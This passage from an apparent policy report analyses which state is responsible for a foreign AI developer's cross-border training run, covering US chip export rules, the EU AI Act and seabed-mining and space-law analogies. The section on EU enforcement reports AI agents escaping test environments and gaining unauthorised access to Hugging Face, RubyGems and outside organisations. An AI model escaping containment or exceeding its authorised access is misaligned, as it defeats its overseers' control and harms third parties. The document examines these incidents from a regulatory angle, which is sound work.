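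The rule has worked better against chipmakers, because they need American suppliers. In 2020 the United States extended it to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same method to chip-making machines, but exempted shipments from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

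### Counting chips against a country or a company

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have used this power to ration computing worldwide. The United States and 18 allies would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, China and other arms-embargoed states would have had almost none, and most other countries would have had a quota. The standard quota was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

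The government therefore had to decide whose quota a chip belonged to, which is close to the question of who answers for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's quota. A company could avoid this by getting its own authorisation. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of authorisation. Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could get a "universal" one, which limited where they could put their computing. Most others could get a "national" one, which gave the company a separate quota in each host country.

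Installing 25,000 H100s in Malaysia would use up half the country's quota if the operator were Malaysian and had only an ordinary licence, but none of it if the operator were American and had a universal authorisation.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, at first those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This included some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Merbau's three-country run of 2.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore have produced weights that needed an American licence to cross a border, although neither the developer nor any of the sites was American.

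The November 2026 rule repealed the control on weights along with the rest of the scheme, so chip origin no longer gives the United States this claim over a finished model.

### The remote-access rule

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly extends the headquarters test for chip buyers to the customers of data centres. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in a listed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The rule also covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between Merbau and the operator would not avoid the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

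Under the rule, the licence is still for the chips, and the customer's use of them determines whether the supplier needs one. This is narrower than the description in *SemiAnalysis* (2026), by the news site AIAIAI.FYI, which says the rule treats remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau has not wholly abandoned its position that selling computing power is not an export.

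If a data centre starts supplying covered customers after its chips arrive, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer, and whoever makes it, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase. The rule also drops the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign server does not exempt them.

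Operators that were already serving covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier services contestable. Operators might comply anyway, because those that don't could be unable to buy their next generation of chips.

The other main part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers all five to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters, or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, are exempt only if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

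### Twelve million TPP in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so 759 H100s exceed the threshold.

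| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

These are small clusters by the standards of frontier AI. At the speed assumed for Merbau's run, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. If the 25,000 chips that Merbau rents in Malaysia are all H100s, their combined TPP is about 396 million, 33 times the threshold.

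The withdrawn scheme was more generous to small buyers. It allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Hogan Lovells. However, the old limit applied to deliveries, while the new one applies to how much computing a site supplies.

An operator cannot avoid the new threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up computing across *linked data centers*, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 300 H100s to Merbau at each of three linked sites, each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, but the total is 14.2 million, so the operator needs a licence.

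The answer is less clear if Merbau rents 700 chips from each of 30 unrelated operators. Each site supplies only 11.1 million TPP. If Merbau trains one model across all of them, its own software connects the sites, but the operators may not be running them as a unified whole. The operators may not know about each other either, and the requirement depends on knowledge.

### Which link decides

How the rule applies depends on the chip's origin, the data centre's location and where the customer's corporate group is headquartered. Changing one fact at a time shows the effect of each. In the table, the American operator is buying new chips for the Malaysian site, and Merbau will rent 25,000 of them.

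| Change to the example | Licence because of Merbau? | Licence because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No, because the operator has US headquarters |
| Malaysian operator | Yes | Yes |
| Site in Germany | Yes | No |
| Merbau's ultimate parent has headquarters in London | No | No |
| Site in Texas | No, because nobody exports the chips | No |
| Chips that do not depend on US technology or parts | No | No |

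The United States acts on the basis of the chips' origin. Whether its remote-access control applies to a customer depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so Merbau's registration in Singapore makes no difference. The destination licence requirement depends on where the site is, but it does not apply if the operator is headquartered in the United States.

The Texas row looks odd because the same Chinese-owned developer could use the same chips from the same desk in London. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American police and courts can at least reach a site in the United States, which may make that gap easier to tolerate.

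### What Chinese developers rented, and what the rule has stopped

Before November, Chinese developers could lawfully rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the new threshold.

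According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies by November 2026. In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Parekh (2026) objects to treating this as a scandal, since the US government had chosen most of the arrangement.

Nvidia had begun to restrict the trade shortly before the rule. It set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

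The market reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

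That figure measures sellers' business, not the cost to Chinese developers, and no leading developer appears to have published its own estimate by early December. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training back to China and run finished models at foreign sites. They would then have to train on domestic chips, imported chips that Washington licenses, or smuggled ones.

Singapore's government responded cautiously. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that officials were assessing a US rule that could end the region's data-centre boom. A spokesperson said that Singapore did not condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government did not publicly dispute Washington's authority to make the rule.

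Malaysia had already changed its law under earlier American pressure. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. It does not appear to have published a detailed response to the November rule. The rule gives it a reason to cooperate, since the bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under American export law.

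### Leverage without responsibility

The halted shipments are good evidence that a supplier state can enforce rules at scale. A host state has to find each forbidden run, whereas the United States can pressure a few chip designers and server makers that depend on its goodwill. These companies also have sales records that no single host government could assemble.

But the supplier's control weakens once the chips have left. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Part of their evidence is that the value of server imports China records from Taiwan is 75 times the value of server exports Taiwan records to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so the gap mainly reflects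 trade through other countries. Nanos and colleagues infer from the very high average prices that many of these servers contain AI chips, which is plausible but leaves the quantity uncertain.

A supplier state also makes decisions for its own reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that the rule's purpose is American national security. In July the bureau had put licence-free chips for approved Emirati buyers in the same package as easier access to military items and satellites. In January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had also allowed case-by-case review of licence applications to send chips like the H200 to China itself. The US government can defend each decision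 as foreign policy, but together they give other states little reason to trust it as a neutral guardian of a treaty.

The November rule contains no test of how safely anyone trains a model. A developer with an American parent could rent 25,000 chips in Malaysia with no safety plan and not trigger the remote-access control, while Merbau would trigger it even if inspectors had approved every step. American companies also compete with the developers that the rule restricts, so other governments will suspect a commercial motive whether or not there is one.

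Granting a licence also does not make the United States answerable for what Merbau does with the chips. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state can be responsible for knowingly helping another state to break international law. Merbau is a company, so selling chips for its use would not normally count. The United States can therefore approve this sale and refuse the next without owing other countries anything for the training run in between.

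The term "the supplier state" in a treaty would not identify a single government. American firms design most of the leading chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. If dependence on a country's technology were enough to make it the supplier state, the Netherlands could claim that status for nearly every advanced chip.

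American leverage may also shrink. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost four fifths of the speed of Nvidia's H100, although Nvidia has since released much faster chips. China struggles to make enough Ascend chips because the United States and its allies restrict the machines and memory it needs. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to fill orders from Chinese chip designers. These limits could preserve the American lead for years, but they also give excluded buyers a reason to finance an alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 Huawei AI servers, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. Malaysia might go ahead with a similar project if Chinese chips were better and more plentiful.

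A treaty should use the supplier state's leverage while it lasts, without making that state answer for the developer. The treaty could require each supplier state to report large chip shipments to the secretariat and to refuse new chips to any site whose host state keeps inspectors out. Members would agree on the grounds for refusal, so the United States could not present an ordinary trade restriction as treaty enforcement. It could still restrict exports for its own reasons, as it does now, but a Malaysian site that lost its supply for those reasons would not have broken the treaty.

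## The state where the model is sold or used

Most of Merbau's customers are in the European Union, so the EU has a claim on the company that is independent of its registration, the data centre and the chips. The EU can set conditions for selling a model there, including conditions on how the developer trained it.

### Who the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to *providers*, which are companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market under their own name. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Pistillo (2025) analyses the wording in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. For AI systems (products built around a model), the article also covers foreign companies if someone uses the system's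 output in the EU.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*), wherever the chips are located. Merbau's three-country run therefore counts as a whole, at about 20 times the threshold. This means the EU already has a version of the aggregation rule that a treaty would need.

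A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold. The provider may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Otherwise it must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

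The Commission has no inspectors in Malaysia, so it depends largely on Merbau's own figure for the computing. Ansari objects that the threshold ignores computing used after training. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that makes many attempts at each question.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Merbau's worldwide turnover were €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

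### What the authorised representative must do

A provider from outside the EU may have no office there for the Commission to contact. Article 54 therefore requires it to appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before it sells a general-purpose model there. Some specialist firms act as representatives for providers.

The representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, cooperate with the authorities, and supply information to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

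The representative mostly handles correspondence. Article 101, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, allows the Commission to fine only providers, so the Commission could not collect Merbau's €60 million from the representative. National authorities can, however, fine representatives for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for neglecting their own tasks. In 2021 an English court held that a similar representative under EU data protection law was not liable for the foreign company's breaches.

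The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows compensation only for certain harms to individuals, such as injury or damaged property. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against its authorised representative in the EU, but no court has decided whether a representative appointed under Article 54 of the AI Act would count.

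If the representative has reason to think that Merbau is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The warning is useful, but the AI Office loses its local contact just as it learns of the suspected breach. A treaty that copied this arrangement could require the representative to stay until a successor took over, and to hold a deposit from which a government could collect fines.

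A fine can be hard to collect without a deposit. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total for building a face-recognition database that included Europeans' photographs. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU, and it does not appear to have paid. Merbau would have more to lose, because the Commission could cut off its European sales.

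### Copyright and training abroad

Through the AI Act, the EU also tries to regulate the copying that happens during training. Developers copy huge numbers of texts and images to train a model, many of them under copyright. EU law allows such copying for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out, while other countries have looser or stricter rules. In *Location Is All You Need*, Rättzén (2024) describes the resulting loophole: a developer can copy the material in a country that permits it, then sell the finished model in countries that prohibit it.

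The loophole has already affected a lawsuit. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs, and Stability replied that the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not prove any training there.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Rättzén reads this as extending EU copyright law to training abroad. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives the example of an American developer that loses the right to sell in the EU because it trained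 on a pirate website in Ukraine. But the example relies on a voluntary code of practice, so it overstates what the law requires.

Poesen objects in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that copyright is territorial: each country's law protects a work only against copying inside that country. On this view, a French novelist whose books Merbau copied in Malaysia has no claim under French law, and a duty to have a policy does not create such a claim.

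Poesen's reading fits the text better, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't add a rule to it. The practical difference may be smaller than it seems. If Merbau ignored every opt-out, the Commission could fine it for lacking a proper policy, even though the novelist could not sue.

Poesen also considers applying the law of the country where the copied material was stored or where the developer is based. A developer could avoid either law by moving its storage or its base, so Poesen is more interested in the effects of the copying, or in weighing several connections together. Rättzén looks to patent law, where treaties already let a country block imports made abroad using a process patented in that country. States could similarly agree on when a market state may judge a model by how its developer trained it.

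Without such an agreement, several market states could make conflicting demands about the same training run. Merbau can fill in 30 different forms, but it can't comply if one state requires it to train a model on certain data and another forbids it.

### The agents that escaped before any sale

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are testing how much authority a market state has over what a developer does before a sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both developers are American but sell in the EU.

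The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was looking specifically into the two developers' incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both developers had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In its requests, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

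Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

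The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion does not seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use, and the developers had meant these tests to stay contained.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a broader argument, which the Commission made to Soares, that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This argument is strongest for a model the provider later sells. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to an internal research model. If OpenAI never sells that model, the Commission will have to show that the Act covered it in some other way.

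As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

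A developer with European customers has good reason to reply whether or not it thinks the law requires it to, so the companies' replies do not settle the legal question. A fine would probably lead to a court ruling that settled it. Even if the Commission won, it would still depend on developers to disclose what happens in their tests. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

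### Models that stay out of the market

A developer can use its best model privately for months before releasing it, or never release it. Pistillo argues that the AI Act often applies to such a model anyway. Under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's "own use in the Union". The exemption for scientific research covers only tools that a developer builds and uses solely for science, so a coding agent that helps to build the next commercial model would not qualify.

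But the recital excludes some purely internal uses, and it is unclear what counts as use "in the Union". Merbau's researchers are in London, outside the EU, so the company could change its legal position under the Act by opening an office in Paris.

| What Merbau does with the model | Does the AI Act apply to Merbau? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in France | Yes |
| Lets only its London staff use it | Probably not |
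| Lets staff in a new Paris office use it | Arguably, on Pistillo's reading |
| Refuses EU customers, but runs a system in Asia whose output a French firm uses | The rules for AI systems may apply |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes, but a recall would not remove the copies |

Downloadable weights make enforcement difficult even when the law plainly applies. The Commission could order Merbau to withdraw the model, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it. Ansari adds that users can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards, and that controls at cloud companies don't reach copies on private machines.

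Merbau could also exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm in Lyon that built the downloaded model into a product and sold it in the EU could then count as the model's provider. The Commission could fine the firm, but the firm would have no training logs and no say over how Merbau trained the model.

Some developers have kept products out of the EU. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a version of its Llama model that handles images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Smaller markets are easier to give up. If following a market's rules costs Merbau €5 million a year, it will comply to keep €400 million of European sales but will probably leave a country where it earns €3 million.

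Making the market state the responsible state would work badly. A model on sale in 150 countries would have 150 responsible states, most of them unable to evaluate it, and an unreleased model might have none. Market states are better placed to support another state that answers for the developer, by demanding documents and refusing to allow sales.

Small states can gain influence by acting together. Malta has about half a million people, but through the EU it sets the same conditions as Germany. Treaty members could similarly pool their markets, and some proposals would have them ban imports of AI from uncertified states. Merbau could still escape that pressure if it made its money by using the model to trade shares and never sold access to it.

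## Treaties that name one responsible state: seabed mining, spacecraft and aircraft

Market states can put pressure on Merbau, but a treaty still has to name the state that answers for the company. Governments faced similar choices when they wrote treaties covering companies that mine the deep seabed, launch satellites or lease out airliners. Those treaties have been in use for decades, long enough to show where each rule fails.

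### A sponsor for each mining company

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, governs mining in what it calls the Area, the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created. Under Article 153, a private company also needs a member state to sponsor it. The sponsor must be the company's state of nationality or a state that effectively controls the company, directly or through its nationals.

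Under Article 4 of Annex III, a company's state of nationality must always sponsor it. Usually that is the only responsible state, but if another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. If a consortium has several nationalities, each of those states must sponsor it.

The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the sponsor's duties in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The convention binds only states, so sponsorship extends its rules to companies. The sponsor must use its own laws to make the company comply. But no state has to sponsor a company, and a company without a sponsor cannot mine under the convention.

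A sponsor owes a duty of due diligence. It is liable only if it neglected that duty and the neglect caused damage, which the claimant has to prove. If two sponsors are liable, the claimant can recover the whole amount from either.

Suppose a mining company sponsored by two states causes $300 million of damage and can pay only $50 million. If negligence by both states caused the damage, the claimant can collect the other $250 million from whichever is easier to sue. If both were diligent, neither owes anything. The chamber found no basis in the convention for some governments' argument that sponsors should cover such a shortfall.

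### Sponsors "of convenience"

The opinion followed a request by Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people. Nauru and Tonga had sponsored private companies to explore the Area in 2008, according to Quimbee's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, a study guide for law students. One question was whether a poor state had lesser obligations than a rich one.

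The chamber held that developed and developing sponsoring states have the same general duties, so Nauru can take on the same basic duty as Germany with far fewer people to carry it out. If the duties differed, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter supervision. The judges warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience sold by open ship registries. They did accept that the precautions a state must take can depend on its scientific and technical capability.

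### What "effectively controlled" means

The requirement for a second sponsor could prevent much of this, because a company run from a rich country would need that country's sponsorship as well. But the convention does not define "effective control", and the negotiating records do not explain the term.

*Effective control* (Whomersley, 2023), a discussion paper for the Authority, describes two competing readings of the term. Effective control belongs either to the state where the company's ultimate economic controller is based (the economic reading) or to the state that regulates the company (the regulatory reading). Whomersley favours the regulatory reading because the convention uses similar words about ships. In 2014 ITLOS found that Panama exercised effective control over the ship *Virginia G* because Panama imposed document checks and safety inspections. The judges attached no importance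 to the owners being Spanish.

The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Working Group* (2025), a set of slides for negotiators, makes the opposing argument. Annex III refers to control by another state "or its nationals", and a private person or company cannot regulate anybody, so control must mean something other than regulation. This is the better argument, because if control meant regulation, the state that registered a company would almost always control it too, and the rule about a second sponsor would hardly ever apply.

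The slides propose asking who has the power to make the company follow instructions. In July 2026 the Netherlands and Canada presented a draft standard based on this "factual" approach. Delegates supported the approach but did not agree on a text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). One delegate raised the case of a parent company that overrules the state of nationality. Others asked what to do when a company has two potential controllers, and how to spare developing countries the cost of proving control.

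The choice would matter for the more complicated version of Merbau's corporate group, where Emirati investors hold 64 per cent of the economic ownership but a Chinese parent holds most of the votes at each level.

| Reading of "effectively controlled" | States that would have to sponsor Merbau |
|---|---|
| Regulatory control | Singapore |
| Economic control, if that means majority ownership | Singapore and the United Arab Emirates |
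| Factual power to direct the company | Singapore and China |

### The Metals Company applies to Washington

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts in the Pacific. Nauru sponsors one and Tonga the other. Canada has joined the convention but sponsors neither, although it presumably should on a factual reading.

In 2025 a third subsidiary, TMC USA, asked the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permits covering many of the same areas. The United States has never joined the convention, and a 1980 American law lets NOAA license mining in international waters. The Authority's secretary-general warned that unilateral mining would violate international law, and the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two sponsored subsidiaries were still meeting their contracts.

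The subsidiaries then took the Authority to ITLOS, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair procedure. Two days later the Authority's council extended the Nauru-sponsored contract by five years. Several governments said that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. The group had kept its contract under the treaty while asking a non-member for permission to mine outside the treaty.

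The American application has since moved forward. In August the company announced that the agency had given public notice of its request (*NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026)). The agency also certified an exploration application from TMC USA, an early step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that officials had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). The agency does not appear to have announced one by early December.

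Nauru can discipline the subsidiary it sponsors, but it has no power over TMC USA. The sponsor's duty covers one company in the group, and the parent can give the same work to another.

### A sponsor for each AI developer

An AI treaty could forbid any developer to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a certificate from the state where it is incorporated. If nationals of another member state controlled the developer, it would need that state's certificate too. To avoid the problem with The Metals Company, each certificate should cover every company under the same control. Members would also have to stop data centres on their territory, and their own cloud companies abroad, from serving an uncertified developer.

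Under a sponsorship rule, Merbau would need certificates from Singapore and China, and the Malaysian site would have to turn it away if either refused. The run could not begin until both governments had accepted responsibility. In the example at the start, by contrast, four governments could each say that the developer was someone else's responsibility while the run continued.

The rule would also give China a veto over a company with researchers in London and customers in Paris. After the Manus affair, other governments would expect China to use it for commercial or strategic reasons. The treaty could require a state that refuses to give reasons within a fixed time, and let the developer apply again if its owners sold control to someone else.

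Members would need a way to challenge a certificate that named the wrong controller. Whomersley notes that a state cannot refuse on its own to recognise another state's sponsorship of seabed mining. It has to raise the matter in the Authority's council, and an unresolved dispute between the Authority and the sponsor can go to the seabed chamber. Air services agreements, which settle which airlines may fly between two countries, let one government challenge the other's choice of airline on grounds of ownership and control. The seabed procedure seems safer for AI, because under the airline procedure a host state could use doubts about a shareholder to shut out a foreign competitor.

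Sponsors can also withdraw. Under the Authority's exploration rules, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the Authority receives notice, or on a later date if the notice specifies one. The company loses its contract if it has not found a new sponsor by then. The former sponsor remains responsible for obligations that arose while it was the sponsor. Merbau's whole training run takes 100 days, so six months would be too long for AI. A withdrawal would have to suspend training immediately.

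The comparison with seabed mining is weakest on what the company gets in return. A mining contract gives its holder exclusive rights to a block of seabed, which helps attract investors. A certificate to train a model gives Merbau no such advantage, because it could train the same model without one, using chips and electricity in a non-member state. The Area also has no host government, whereas every data centre stands on some state's territory, and that state might let an uncertified training run go ahead.

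### Several launching states and one register

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. This is stricter than the general rule on state responsibility for private companies. Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", but the treaty does not define the appropriate state. National space laws commonly cover both launches from a state's territory and launches by its companies abroad, so two governments may have to license the same launch.

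A licence requirement does little if no one at the launch site checks for the licence. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate four tiny satellites. The commission refused because it feared they would be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. That December, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 to settle the case, but the commission could not bring the satellites down.

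Two later treaties use a more concrete concept, the *launching state*. The Liability Convention of 1972 defines this as a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. A satellite can have several launching states, and the Registration Convention of 1975 requires them to agree on which one will enter it in its national register and report it to the United Nations. Under the Outer Space Treaty, that state keeps jurisdiction and control over the object.

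The other launching states remain liable. If falling debris destroys a building, each is liable for the whole loss, whether or not it was at fault. They can divide the cost by contract, but this does not limit what the victim's state can claim from any one of them. For damage in space, such as from a collision, a launching state is liable only if it was at fault.

Several states can qualify for a single satellite, as with Iridium 33, an American company's communications satellite. A similar definition for AI would cover even more states for Merbau's run in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand if the same American operator ran all three sites.

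| Link | Iridium 33 | Merbau's three-country run |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the launch or run | Russia, whose rocket carried it | United States, through the operator |
| Procures it | United States, through the company | Singapore, through Merbau |
| Provides the territory | Kazakhstan | Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand |
| Provides the facility | Russia, which leases the Baikonur launch site | United States, through the operator |

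The entries for the United States and Singapore rely on a somewhat broad reading of the space treaties, because it is disputed whether a private company's purchase makes its state a launching state. An AI treaty would have to settle this explicitly.

In 2009 Iridium 33 collided with a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251. Russia was a launching state for both satellites. No government appears to have brought a claim under the Liability Convention, and proving fault would have been hard. The convention has worked better when the facts were simpler. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, relying partly on the convention, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

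Selling a satellite in orbit causes a different problem, because the new owner's state does not become a launching state. In 1998 Intelsat, then an intergovernmental organisation, transferred several satellites to New Skies, a Dutch company. The Netherlands later told the United Nations that it accepted responsibility for the satellites but was not their launching state. It therefore supervised the company but would not owe compensation if one of the satellites crashed. Launching states stay liable for satellites that their companies have sold to foreigners.

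### A register of large training runs

Under the space model, the states connected with a large AI run would have to choose one of them to register it. If the governments chose Singapore for Merbau's three-country run, Singaporean officials would check the declared total and sites and issue a registration number, and no site could start work without one. Space law lets a state report an object to the United Nations after launch, but an AI run would have to be registered beforehand. It therefore could not start if the governments failed to agree on a registering state.

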